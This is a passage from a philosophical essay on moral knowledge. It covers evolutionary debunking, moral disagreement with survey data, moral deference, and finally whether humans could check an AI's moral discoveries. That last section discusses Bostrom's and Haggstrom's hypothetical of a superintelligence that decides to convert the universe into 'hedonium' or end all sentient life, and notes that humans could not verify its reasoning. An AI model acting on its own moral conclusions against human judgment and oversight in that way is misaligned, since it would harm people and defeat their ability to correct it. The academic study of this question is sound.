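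In another version, a witch throws a dart at the periodic table. She writes the element it hits into the formula and makes the politician associate that element with apple pie. Rosie's feelings are now good evidence of what is in the envelope, although the envelope still has no effect on her. So a third factor can solve the problem if it influences both the beliefs and the facts. Enoch's third factor does not influence the moral facts, because nothing that happened in evolution made survival good. Carlsmith concludes that if moral facts cause nothing and nothing in the natural world determines what they are, we are as badly placed as Rosie is in the version without the witch. We may be worse off, since Rosie at least knows that there is an envelope.

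The example seems to answer Vavova, since Rosie can see that she has a problem without knowing anything about what the formula favours. But she does know that people can write almost any formula on a piece of paper, which is why helium seems so unlikely. Realists need not agree that morality could have required almost anything. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right about the moral fixed points, no possible morality for beings like us permits killing people for fun, so we are like someone who knows part of the formula before anyone opens the envelope. Evers and Streumer would add that we know only what morality would forbid if there were any moral truths.

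Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out theory of what separates Rosie's case from our trust in perception. But he thinks realists really want people to hold true moral beliefs *because* they are true, as someone with good eyesight believes that a lion is there because it is. Realists would get this if moral facts caused moral beliefs, as Shafer-Landau suggests they might. But they would then be making a claim about why people hold their moral beliefs, which psychologists and historians might be able to explain just as well without appealing to moral facts.

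## What moral disagreement shows about moral knowledge

If people believed moral truths because they were true, we might expect careful people to end up with much the same moral beliefs. They often don't. Some philosophers conclude from this that there are no moral facts, while others conclude that there may well be moral facts, but that we don't know what they are where we disagree.

### From disagreement to no moral facts

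Mackie gave the best-known version of the first argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he admitted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

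People who grew up with monogamy might approve of it for that reason even if it really were better, so explaining moral views by upbringing doesn't settle whether moral facts exist. To conclude that there are none, a critic needs a further premise, such as that people in favourable conditions would come to agree on any moral truth. Shafer-Landau can reject this premise, because if even an ideal judge could be mistaken, two ideal judges could disagree. But he has a reason not to separate truth from agreement entirely, since he has described realism about moral facts that nobody could know as "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal".

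Brian Leiter, who takes his argument from Nietzsche, points out that moral philosophers have spent over two thousand years without agreeing on what makes acts right. He thinks the best explanation is that different theories satisfy different philosophers' psychological needs, and that there are no moral facts to rule any of the theories out. Shafer-Landau replies that if intractable disagreement showed that a subject had no facts, "the whole of philosophy must be demoted". Philosophers have argued for just as long about free will, for example, but there is still a fact about whether people have it.

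### McGrath's argument

The American philosopher Sarah McGrath leaves the existence of moral facts alone and asks whether we know them. Her argument, from 2008, is short:

1. On hotly contested moral questions, other people deny what we believe, and we have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that we are.
2. If someone denies what you believe, and you have no more reason to think that she is mistaken than that you are, then you don't know it.
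3. So we don't know the answers to hotly contested moral questions.

The second premise is plausible in everyday cases. Suppose two neighbours remember different days for the rubbish collection, and neither has the better memory. One of them may be right, but it seems that neither knows the collection day until they check. McGrath takes the condition from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of having "no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in my own".

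A reason for distrusting the other person has to be independent of the dispute. If a man could dismiss his neighbour's memory just because she named a day he thinks is wrong, he could dismiss anyone who disagreed with him about anything. A fanatic with coherent beliefs could dismiss us in the same way.

In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) explains how McGrath defends the first premise. The public argues about evolution, but people who accept it can point to a consensus of biologists. McGrath thinks that there may be experts in ethics, but that we have no uncontroversial way to identify them, and that the people who have studied moral questions most still disagree.

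Many philosophers accept a related principle called conciliationism, which holds that if you learn that someone as well informed and as good at reasoning as you disagrees with you, you should give up your belief or at least become less confident in it. This principle is more troubling than McGrath's conclusion, because a belief can fall short of knowledge and still be reasonable to act on.

Neither principle threatens every moral belief. Almost everyone thinks pain is bad and parents should look after their children. Error theorists deny even this, but they are few, and McGrath thinks being such an outlier is itself a reason not to treat someone as equally reliable. So her argument applies only where opinion is fairly evenly divided.

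### How evenly philosophers are divided

The largest source of figures is a survey that Bourget and Chalmers carried out in late 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table gives the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some people chose more than one answer, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

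| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1%, other 11.8% | 1,718 |
| Which normative theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6%, other 18.2% | About 1,740 |
| May we ordinarily eat animals and animal products? | Both 48.0%, only animal products 26.5%, neither 18.4%, other 9.9% | About 1,765 |
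| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 81.7%, no 13.1%, other 5.4% | About 1,120 |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75.1%, yes 17.7%, other 7.1% | About 1,120 |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. No theory comes close to a majority. If we count only people who chose a single theory, virtue ethics has 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4% and deontology 19.7%.

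Philosophers are often less evenly divided on practical questions. Capital punishment is one of McGrath's examples, but philosophers who oppose it outnumber those who defend it by more than four to one. Other experts, however, split evenly on some questions. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, reports a survey in which half of American bioethicists thought clinicians may help a patient die if the patient asks.

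Philosophers with different theories can agree about particular cases. This helps Shafer-Landau, because the principles he considers self-evident are about things like taunting the vulnerable, and he can admit that nobody yet knows which general theory is correct.

But not all of the 62.1% who favour realism agree with him. When Bourget and Chalmers offered about 1,025 respondents a finer choice, 31.6% favoured naturalist realism and 26.6% favoured non-naturalism, which is his kind of realism. 20.8% favoured constructivism, 10.6% expressivism (a form of non-cognitivism) and 5.3% error theory.

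There are also reasons not to infer the truth from the survey's results. Those who replied may differ from those who didn't, and men were much more likely to reply than women. People who share teachers, politics or a religion don't reach their opinions independently, so a thousand philosophers provide far fewer than a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it.

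They also compared the answers the same people gave in 2009 and 2020. Most positions had a net gain or loss of less than two percentage points. This suggests that philosophers seldom change their minds, though the net change would also be small if equal numbers had changed their minds in opposite directions.

McGrath could reply that philosophers' opinions aren't the ones that matter, since she thinks academics deserve no more trust about morality than other people. Sherman points out that treating everyone as equally reliable is less modest than it sounds. In 2014, a large majority of Americans told Gallup that human cloning was wrong. On that view, someone who tentatively thought cloning might be acceptable would have to become very confident that it wasn't, just because most people said so.

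### Slavery

If everyone's moral judgment counts equally, people in the past should count too. The philosopher David Killoren has suggested that most people in history who judged such things at least as well as we do probably found slavery acceptable. McGrath's argument would then seem to imply that we don't know slavery is wrong.

Killoren may well be wrong about the numbers. Sherman notes that most surviving opinions are those of powerful people, who were also the most likely to profit from slavery. Hardly anyone recorded what enslaved people thought.

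We also have reasons to distrust slavery's defenders that don't assume slavery was wrong. Many of them made money from it, and we know from other subjects that money distorts judgment. We can discount a tobacco company's opinion about whether smoking causes cancer, for example, without knowing anything about lungs. Defenders of American slavery also relied on false beliefs about race. In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) argued that McGrath had given too little support for her first premise and that it is probably false. McGrath later conceded that their opponents' financial interests gave abolitionists good reason to think themselves better placed to judge.

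Killoren objects that many defenders of slavery had the same facts as its opponents and didn't contradict themselves. Perhaps some of them believed falsehoods about race only because they wanted to keep their slaves, but that would also be a reason to distrust them.

Interests can distort judgment on both sides, and enslaved people had the strongest interest in abolition. But many abolitionists, such as the British politician William Wilberforce, stood to gain nothing from it. We can therefore set aside everyone with a stake in the matter and still find people who condemned slavery. McGrath's argument fails here because its first premise is false in the case of slavery, even if its second is true.

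### The moral status of animals

McGrath asks whether one side in any controversy today depends as clearly on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias as the defenders of slavery did. Whether we may eat animals is a harder test than slavery, because many of the people who disagree about it are informed and careful.

In the 2020 survey, 48.0% of philosophers thought it ordinarily permissible to eat both animals and animal products, while 44.9% thought it wrong to eat at least the animals. Among specialists in normative ethics, the share who thought it wrong was only slightly higher, at 48.7%. Most of those who thought eating animals permissible weren't assuming that animals have no minds. Nearly nine in ten of the philosophers who answered a question about consciousness accepted that cats are conscious, and about two thirds said the same of fish.

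A vegetarian could say that meat-eaters are biased because they enjoy meat and don't want to think they are doing wrong. This reason doesn't assume that eating meat is wrong, and many meat-eaters would probably admit that it has some force. But it is weaker than the corresponding point about slave-owners. Philosophers who eat meat could give it up without losing their livelihoods, and a vegetarian who has avoided it for 20 years may be reluctant to conclude that she didn't need to.

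*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* proposes tests for the claim that we are better placed than our opponents. The case for this is stronger if almost everyone who considers the matter would agree that we have some advantage, if our opponents would agree too, and if we can explain why they haven't noticed their disadvantage. Sherman thinks supporters of equality for women and of same-sex marriage may be able to meet such conditions.

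Neither side in the debate about eating animals clearly meets these conditions. A vegetarian who has thought hard about the arguments may still reasonably believe that eating meat is wrong, but if McGrath's second premise is right, it is doubtful that she *knows* it.

### Whether a justified belief can survive dissent

Shafer-Landau rejects the principle behind such arguments. He thinks a belief can remain justified even when intelligent people deny it and the believer can't persuade them. Someone who understands why it is wrong to humiliate people for fun still has the same justification after she meets a fanatic who denies it.

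We already accept this in some cases. In the survey, 96 philosophers, or 5.4% of those who answered, leaned towards scepticism about the external world, but nobody thinks that we should therefore stop believing in physical objects. A critic can answer that these sceptics are heavily outnumbered. When half of the informed people disagree with us, their dissent may be evidence that we have misunderstood something. Shafer-Landau's reply is therefore much more convincing for moral beliefs about humiliating people than for moral beliefs about eating meat.

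His other reply is that philosophers also disagree about whether disagreement undermines justification. If it does, nobody is justified in believing that it does. Sampson develops this reply in detail in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*. Many excellent epistemologists reject conciliationism, and nearly all its defenders admit that some of these opponents are as capable as they are. By their own standard, they should suspend judgment about conciliationism, so they can't rationally use it to conclude that we should suspend judgment about the morality of eating meat or of abortion.

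Sampson says the same of a broader argument by Justin Horn, which threatens even undisputed moral beliefs. Horn supposes that there are widespread moral disagreements that would persist among people who had all the non-moral facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. A possible example is whether trees have value apart from their use to sentient creatures. Many of these people would then have reached false beliefs despite using the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly. Horn concludes that we shouldn't trust any of the method's results without some special reason to think it works in our own case.

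But epistemologists use reflective equilibrium too, and they are about as divided as moral philosophers. When Bourget and Chalmers asked what justifies beliefs, 33.6% favoured reliabilism, 25.2% non-reliabilist foundationalism and 23.7% coherentism. If Horn's argument undermines ethics, it also undermines his own premises about when to trust a method.

### The sceptic's answer

Some sceptics have tried to exempt conciliationism from its own rule. Adam Elga argues that any coherent rule for forming beliefs must require people to trust it, since otherwise following the rule could require them to disregard it. He concludes that we should give weight to our opponents' opinions about everything except conciliationism. David Christensen, also a conciliationist, objects that people who are fallible about everything else are presumably fallible about disagreement too. Sampson points out that this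 dispute gives conciliationists another reason to suspend judgment about Elga's defence.

Christensen's own answer is better. He accepts that nobody can now be confident in conciliationism, but says it may still be true. Evidence is sometimes misleading, and the current state of opinion among epistemologists may be an example. Sampson agrees that he hasn't shown conciliationism to be false.

A sceptic could add that disagreement can lower our confidence in a moral view even if we aren't sure conciliationism is correct. Suppose a woman was 90% confident that eating meat is wrong before she learned how many thoughtful people disagree. She now thinks it equally likely that conciliationism is correct and she should drop to 50%, or that she should stay at 90%. If she averages the two, she ends up at 70%. Philosophers could dispute the averaging as well, but it would be odd if a serious possibility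 that she should be less confident made no difference to how confident she should be.

So the self-undermining reply prevents the sceptic from *establishing* that we lack moral knowledge wherever we disagree. But it doesn't give the woman any new reason to think she is right about meat, or explain why she should treat that dispute differently from the one about the rubbish collection.

### What agreement would prove

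Some realists cite moral agreement as evidence for their view. People once argued bitterly about slavery, but hardly anyone defends it now. Scientific realists similarly say that scientists have converged on certain theories because those theories are at least roughly true. Parfit hoped for more convergence in ethics because he thought people had been reasoning about morality without religion for only a short time.

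People can agree because they share a bias. Slave-owners often agreed with one another about slavery, and AI models trained on much the same text may agree only because of that shared training. Agreement is better evidence of moral truth when people reach it from different starting points and against their own interests. Some of the people who came to accept the case against slavery had profited from slavery, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the case is right.

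Even unbiased agreement might come from shared values. Nearly all people want to avoid pain and domination and can sympathize with others. Once they have the facts right and set their interests aside, we would expect them to condemn slavery, whether or not it is wrong independently of anyone's stance. Milo's constructivism predicts this agreement at least as well as Shafer-Landau's realism. Mackie could also explain it by saying that our ways of life have become more alike.

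Two laboratories with rival theories can get the same measurement because they are measuring the same thing. If moral facts cause nothing, they can't lead people to agree in this way.

Agreement among humans can help rule out bias, but it does little to show whether we share a truth or only a set of values. Darwin suggested that if humans were raised like hive-bees, sisters would think it their duty to kill their brothers. If a philosopher from such a species came to agree with us that this is wrong, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared truth.

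## Whether to believe a moral claim on someone else's word

Learning what other people think can give someone a reason to doubt a moral belief, but it is less clear whether it can give them a good enough reason to adopt a new one. Someone who knows no chemistry can believe a chemist who says that a compound dissolves in alcohol. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman who treats a moral question the same way (quoted in Lewis 2020). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realized that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

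Many philosophers find this odd. Eleanor's belief is an example of moral deference, believing a moral claim because someone else says so, without grasping the reasons for it. Hyun (2017) explains in *Essays on Moral Realism* that some kinds of moral deference bother almost nobody. Someone who wants to know which Nazi officials committed the worst atrocities can ask a friend who has studied the history, because the friend knows more of the non-moral facts. A drunk man can ask the designated driver whether he should apologize for a joke, and a four-year-old can believe that stealing is wrong because her father says so. But Eleanor is a sober adult, and her friend need not know more than she does about farms or animals. Hyun, following McGrath, calls deference like hers pure moral deference.

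If moral truths are stance-independent facts, it is puzzling that Eleanor's belief should seem any odder than a belief about a chemical compound.

### An argument against realism

McGrath turned this puzzle into a challenge to realists, which Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, set out as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
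2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

Shafer-Landau would find it hard to deny premise 1. In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) argues that if moral truths don't depend on us, it would be a huge coincidence if everyone were able to discover all of them. Even if everyone could in principle, some people would have learned more than others. Most of us think children should defer to their parents, and the gap in moral knowledge between them doesn't close when the child turns eighteen.

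The conclusion is too strong, since a true theory can have consequences that feel strange. Hyun's version claims only that our unease is evidence against realism, because some rival theories can explain it and realism can't. An emotivist like Ayer can say that Eleanor's friend has no truth to pass on. A simple subjectivist thinks that when Eleanor calls eating meat wrong she is reporting her own disapproval, and it would be strange for Eleanor to ask a friend what she herself disapproves of. A constructivist can say that Eleanor mistakenly treats morality as a set of facts that existed before anyone thought about them.

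Hyun replies that these explanations also count against deference that nobody minds. If there were no moral truth to pass on, the four-year-old's deference would be as pointless as Eleanor's. The constructivist's explanation has a different problem. People clearly made up the rules of fashion and etiquette, yet nobody finds it odd when a man takes his wife's word that a brown jacket would be unfashionable.

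Fletcher offers a subtler explanation in *Moral Testimony*. According to Hyun, Fletcher thinks it is very difficult to form sentiments like anger and guilt just because someone says they are appropriate. If moral judgments are sentiments of this kind, Eleanor probably can't do what she is attempting. Hyun objects that forming them this way should be equally difficult for the child and the drunk man. Realists can also accept much of what Fletcher says about sentiments. They can hold that Eleanor has a true belief about meat, and that it seems odd because the feelings that usually go with such a belief are missing.

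Davia and Palmira defend realism differently. They say that in cases of pure deference the two people have the same evidence and are equally clever and unbiased, and that in any subject it is irrational to defer completely to someone no better placed than oneself. A critic might answer that one of the two people could still be a better judge of morality. Davia and Palmira think the critic can't say this, because it would concede that there are moral facts to judge. But the critic is assuming realism only to show that it has an awkward consequence, which is a good way to argue against a view.

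McGrath does not treat the puzzle as decisive, and a realist can accept her own explanation of our unease, which is about understanding. *Sarah McGrath, Moral Knowledge*, a review of her later book, reports that she sees no necessary connection between realism and the existence of moral experts. Another review, Phillips's *Moral Knowledge* (2020), quotes her working hypothesis that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, which include believing what others tell us.

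### Knowledge without understanding

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about streets. A man who wonders whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the animal's suffering types in his question and gets the correct answer. Howell supposes that moral truths are objective and that we know the app is reliable, but he still thinks something is wrong with relying on it.

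If he is right, the difficulty of finding a trustworthy adviser can't fully explain our unease. He makes the same point with the example of a man who has lost his memory. If the man discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But it seems odd for him to readopt the belief that abortion is wrong just because he discovers he once held it, even though he has no more reason to distrust his former self about abortion than about his wife's name.

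One explanation is that the app gives people knowledge without understanding. On Hills's account, which Howell quotes, understanding why something is true involves several abilities. If Eleanor understood why eating meat is wrong, she could usually:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that it is wrong when given the reasons;
- draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons;
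- give the right reasons when told that it is wrong;
- give the right reasons for a similar conclusion.

Eleanor may be unable to do most of these things. If someone asks her about eating mussels or wearing leather, she will have to go back to her friend. She also can't give a doubter any reason except that her friend said so. One possible reason not to trust moral testimony, listed in *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), is that we should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make our own judgments.

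Hills and McGrath also think that an action loses some of its moral worth if the person doesn't understand why it is right. Howell answers with two children whose priest tells them that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, whereas Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally learned this from the priest, but he isn't her reason for being honest. This is a fair reply, but Sally still doesn't know what makes lying wrong, so she falls short of McGrath's ideal of acting for the reasons that make an action right.

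Other cases suggest that understanding is not the whole explanation. Howell's Sam has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. He asks the app which theory is true, and it answers utilitarianism. He can now explain, at least as well as any utilitarian, why he should cut up a healthy man to save five patients. He has all the abilities on Hills's list, but it still seems wrong for him to settle the matter by asking the app.

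People also make moral judgments without understanding them. Many think the tram driver may steer onto the other track but the surgeon may not take the healthy man's organs, yet can't say what the difference is. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out that we generally let people rely on such intuitions. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) makes a similar objection and adds that deferring sometimes puts people in a better position to become virtuous than relying on their own intuitions does.

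### Beliefs that leave character unformed

Howell's own explanation is that a belief taken from the app has little connection with the person's character. A generous woman gives reliably, feels glad to give and believes that she should, and each of these strengthens the others. Someone who learns from the app that he should give to charity gains only the belief, and he may resent giving even if he does it.

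Howell uses two characters to show how this differs from a lack of understanding. Urkel is an expert in moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He has to ask the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, but once he knows it is, he can work out and explain everything that follows. Ursula can't explain her moral views or follow a sophisticated argument, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Most people would think better of Ursula, though Urkel understands far more. Howell admits she would be better still if she understood her reasons, because she could then deal with unfamiliar cases and teach her children.

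This explains why we can take the chemist's word that a compound dissolves in alcohol, since nobody expects us to have feelings about that. It also explains why deferring to others about obvious moral truths is especially disturbing. We would think something was wrong with an adult who had to ask whether suffering was bad.

Fileva doubts that missing feelings can be the problem with moral deference. Someone may feel nothing about a disaster in a distant country but judge from the reasons that it is terrible, and nobody thinks she formed this belief improperly. Howell can accept this, because he criticizes the person and not the way the belief was formed. He thinks that people who need to defer often should, and that young children must if they are to become moral agents at all. But he claims that, other things being equal, it would have been better to gain the same knowledge without deferring.

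Neither Hills nor Howell gives a reason to think that Eleanor's belief is false or that she doesn't know it is true. A realist can therefore accept either explanation of our unease, though Eleanor still has to decide whether to take her friend's word.

### Ordinary advice

Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference by pointing out that people take moral advice all the time. In an example from Davia and Palmira, a teacher worries that he is too annoyed with a disruptive student to grade the student's paper fairly, so he asks a colleague what grade it deserves and gives it that grade. This seems conscientious, and he would be a worse teacher if he insisted on relying on his own judgment.

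According to Fileva, Sliwa thinks that when deference does look bad, something other than the deference is at fault. Someone who has to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong was already morally ignorant before he asked. Taking one person's word on a controversial question is risky in any subject.

Fileva thinks moral questions still differ from other questions. If two friends are eating out and both can do the arithmetic, one can let the other work out the tip to save himself the trouble, but saving himself trouble isn't a good enough reason to let her decide whether a war is unjust. Fileva concludes that moral deference needs a justification that other deference usually doesn't, and that people often have one. The teacher's annoyance with his student is a good justification, whereas Eleanor seems to have had none except convenience.

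Fileva traces this expectation to our commitment to governing ourselves as a moral community, and Hyun similarly thinks that much of our unease reflects moral deference being unfair and bad for society. This seems plausible, because if nearly everyone deferred to the same few people, hardly anyone would notice their mistakes.

### Reducing the risk of doing wrong

Enoch's defence in *Moral Deference* is more demanding. He argues that, other things being equal, we are morally required to minimize our risk of doing wrong. If an adviser is more likely than we are to be right, we may therefore be required to defer to her.

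Suppose a landlord called Ruth has promised a flat to a new tenant from Monday. The present tenant's lease has run out, but his mother is dying in the hospital across the street and he begs to stay another month. Ruth must either break her promise or put him out, and we can assume that exactly one of these would be wrong. On questions like this Ruth is wrong 30% of the time and her sister Dinah is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent of each other, their answers to 100 such questions would look like this on average:

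| | Dinah right | Dinah wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 63 | 7 |
| Ruth wrong | 27 | 3 |

Ruth and Dinah disagree about 34 of the 100 questions, and Dinah is right about 27 of those. So when they disagree, Ruth has about a 79% chance of doing wrong if she follows her own judgment, and about a 21% chance if she follows Dinah's. Ruth might prefer to act on reasons she understands, but it would be rather self-indulgent to expose two other people to that much extra risk for her moral development. Enoch's argument seems very strong in this case.

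The case for following Dinah is weaker if one mistake would be much worse than the other. Suppose Dinah says that Ruth should put the tenant out, but wrongly putting him out would be five times as serious as wrongly breaking the promise. Multiplying the chance of each mistake by its seriousness gives about 1.03 for following Dinah (7/34 × 5) and about 0.79 for letting the tenant stay (27/34 × 1). Ruth should then let him stay, even though Dinah is probably right. This is a form of moral hedging. Tarsney (2017) explains in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that advocates of hedging consider both how likely a moral theory is to be true and how strong its reasons are. Enoch can agree, since his principle applies only when other things are equal. But Ruth needs a moral judgment to reach the figure of five, and perhaps she should ask Dinah about that too.

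The argument also supports heeding a warning more than accepting a permission. Suppose Ruth hasn't promised the flat to anyone, so that letting the tenant stay can't be wrong. If she thinks it would be wrong to put him out and Dinah says it would be fine, putting him out gives her a 21% chance of doing wrong, and letting him stay gives her none. Similarly, since hardly anyone thinks giving up meat is wrong, Eleanor would reduce her risk of doing wrong by giving it up, even if her friend were no more reliable than she is. Enoch's argument may give her a reason to stop eating meat, but it doesn't require her to believe that eating it is wrong.

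### Sreenivasan's plea

Sreenivasan thinks that even defenders of deference concede too much when they agree that something is wrong with it. He imagines that a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. His flat is tiny and he has a baby. He could put the cousin on the floor, pay for a modest hotel with some difficulty, or find a friend with a spare couch, and he wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. His friend Gina, whom he knows to be a good judge of generosity, says that it doesn't, and that he could offer the couch and the floor and let his cousin choose. He believes her, though he doesn't see why she is right.

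Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better if he understood. But suppose he can't. Then he can only defer, guess or do nothing, and none of these would give him understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to avoid deferring. If he could work out the answer and that would be the best thing to do, he would be wrong not to try. But he would be equally wrong if he guessed instead, so the fault is in giving up on thinking rather than in trusting Gina.

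This works well for a single decision but less well as a habit, because people often become able to understand moral questions by struggling with earlier ones. Someone who asks Gina every time may never get better at judging generosity, and he won't know what to do when she is away. Sreenivasan could reply that this gives him a reason to start practising, but on easier questions than the one raised by his cousin's visit.

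### How to recognize a moral expert

Sreenivasan simply supposes that he knows Gina is reliable, and the example of Ruth and Dinah depends on exact error rates. In real life, it is very difficult to find out how reliable a moral adviser is.

A weather forecaster's record is easy to check. If she gave an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should have rained on about 80 of them. Anyone who can tell whether it is raining can count the wet days, even if they can't forecast the weather. To check Dinah's record in the same way, Ruth would have to compare Dinah's past answers with the correct ones, which she can identify only by using her own moral beliefs.

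Suppose Ruth goes through 100 of Dinah's past judgments and finds that she agrees with 66 of them. We would expect this if Ruth is wrong 30% of the time and Dinah 10%. But we would also expect it if Dinah is wrong 30% of the time and Ruth 10%, in which case Ruth should trust herself, or even if Ruth is wrong 70% of the time and Dinah 90%. Ruth can't tell which of these is true from how often they agree. If they were forecasting the weather, she could find out by comparing their forecasts with the actual weather.

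Howell describes the difficulty as a dilemma. To establish that an adviser has been right in the past, it seems we must already be able to recognize the moral truth. So either we can't establish her record or we don't need her advice. The problem is worst for people who most need help, since a fanatic who checks advisers against his own beliefs will choose another fanatic.

Howell doesn't think the dilemma is as serious as it looks. Ruth might be a good judge of promises, find that Dinah is too, and then trust Dinah about the care of the dying, which Ruth knows little about. She could also rely on Dinah's reputation, as most of us do with scientists. In the most advanced parts of science, only a few people can assess one another's work, and we defer to them anyway. But scientists' theories often lead to predictions, medicines or machines that outsiders can test, whereas if Ruth asks Dinah's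 admirers how they know she is wise, they will probably say they have found her judgments to be right.

Sreenivasan makes the task easier by looking for people who are reliable about a single virtue. Gina can be an excellent judge of generosity without knowing how to weigh generosity against justice. We can also test people on easy cases. Anyone who knows what kindness is knows that it is kind to help an old lady across the street, so we needn't trust someone who denies this. But nearly everyone gets the easy cases right, so they do little to distinguish a good adviser from an ordinary one. Hard cases would, but we need advice on those because we don't know the answers ourselves.

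Ruth can check whether Dinah knows the facts, stands to gain from the answer, contradicts herself or has ever admitted a mistake, all without relying on her own view of the question. These checks can give her good reason to rule out some advisers, but a well-informed, disinterested and consistent person can still be wrong about what matters. It is also unclear whom she should consider. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* distinguishes people who give better moral guidance than most from people who behave better than most. Moral philosophers are the usual candidates for the first group, but a philosopher may behave badly, and someone as good as Ursula may be unable to say what anyone else should do.

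Perhaps Ruth doesn't need to check. Howell points out that we believe a stranger's directions without first confirming that the stranger is reliable, and that if we always had to confirm a source before trusting it, we would never know anything. This is a good reason not to demand proof of Dinah's reliability. But we will find out that the stranger was wrong when we reach the wrong street, while someone who takes bad moral advice may never learn that it was bad.

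Hindsight could mislead Ruth about whether Dinah's advice was good. We often come to see that our parents were right about things we couldn't understand as children, but people who grew up in slave-owning families also came to agree with their parents. If Ruth follows Dinah for years, Dinah's advice will influence the beliefs Ruth later uses to assess it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. She can reduce this danger by also asking people who didn't learn their morals from Dinah or from one another, though if they disagree, she will again have to decide whom to trust.

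## Whether a machine's moral discoveries could be checked

Ruth can't easily tell whether her sister Dinah is a better judge of morality than she is, even though they agree about most questions. A machine that had thought about morality more carefully than any human would be even harder to assess, because its most valuable answers would be ones that nearly everyone rejects or nobody has considered.

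### The hope for a moral microscope

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, suggest that if there are moral facts to discover, an artificial intelligence (AI) might work as a "moral microscope". Just as microscopes let people find infectious organisms too small to see with the naked eye, an AI might detect moral facts that people miss because they are biased or don't understand the effects of what they do. For example, people tend to become less willing to help each victim as the number of victims grows, and a machine need not have this weakness. An error theorist would think the comparison misguided because he believes there are no moral facts to detect. A constructivist like Milo could still use a machine to work out what his contractors would choose.

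The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised similar hopes. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), he argued that to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence (a machine whose general intelligence far exceeds ours) could easily surpass us at it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considers giving such a machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. The designers would have to build this goal in because, as Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a machine could know what it morally ought to do and have no motivation to do it.

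Bostrom saw that the moral truth might be terrible for us. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes his example of a machine that discovers that an act is right only if it produces the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die. Haggstrom adds that the machine might also find that every life contains more suffering than pleasure, in which case the best world would have nobody in it. Most people say they are happy on the whole, but evolution may have given us false beliefs about that too.

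If a machine reached such a conclusion, we would need to know whether it had discovered something or made a mistake. Frank and Klincewicz point out that we could check its answer only against our other values, principles and judgments about cases, a method called reflective equilibrium. We would learn nothing from an answer that passed because we already accepted it, such as that we shouldn't torture people for fun. If the machine concluded that all sentient life should end, its answer would fail the check, and nearly everyone would decide that the machine was faulty.

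People who doubt a microscope can test it on a hair, which they can also see without it. The theory of lenses then gives them a reason to expect it to work on smaller things. We could test a machine built to detect moral truths on easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to taunt the vulnerable for fun. But we have no theory of how the machine would detect wrongness, so its correct answers on easy cases would give us little reason to trust its more surprising ones.

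Frank and Klincewicz mention a possible way round this for realists like Sturgeon, who think moral facts have effects. A machine could detect those effects, and we could then look for them by other means. In his 2003 book, Shafer-Landau denies that moral facts cause anything, so on his view neither a machine nor a person can detect them by their effects. He could say that the machine would learn moral principles as we do, by understanding and thinking about them, but with fewer mistakes. The machine might then gain moral knowledge without our having any way to tell that it had.

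### Taking a moral claim on faith

Accepting a moral claim on faith here means accepting it without understanding the reasons for it and without independent evidence that its source is reliable. Someone who believes a chemist about a compound may not understand the reasons, but she isn't relying on faith, because she has plenty of evidence that chemists are reliable about such things. Nor is someone who sees for herself why a claim is true, since she doesn't need its source to be reliable.

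In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) illustrate the difference with two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window and let her look. If he points, she doesn't have to trust him. She can learn from him even when he isn't serious. He has a running joke that she got the statistics wrong in her latest paper, and one day the joke makes her think back over her draft and find a real mistake. A machine with no moral knowledge could likewise draw someone's attention to a moral reason they had overlooked.

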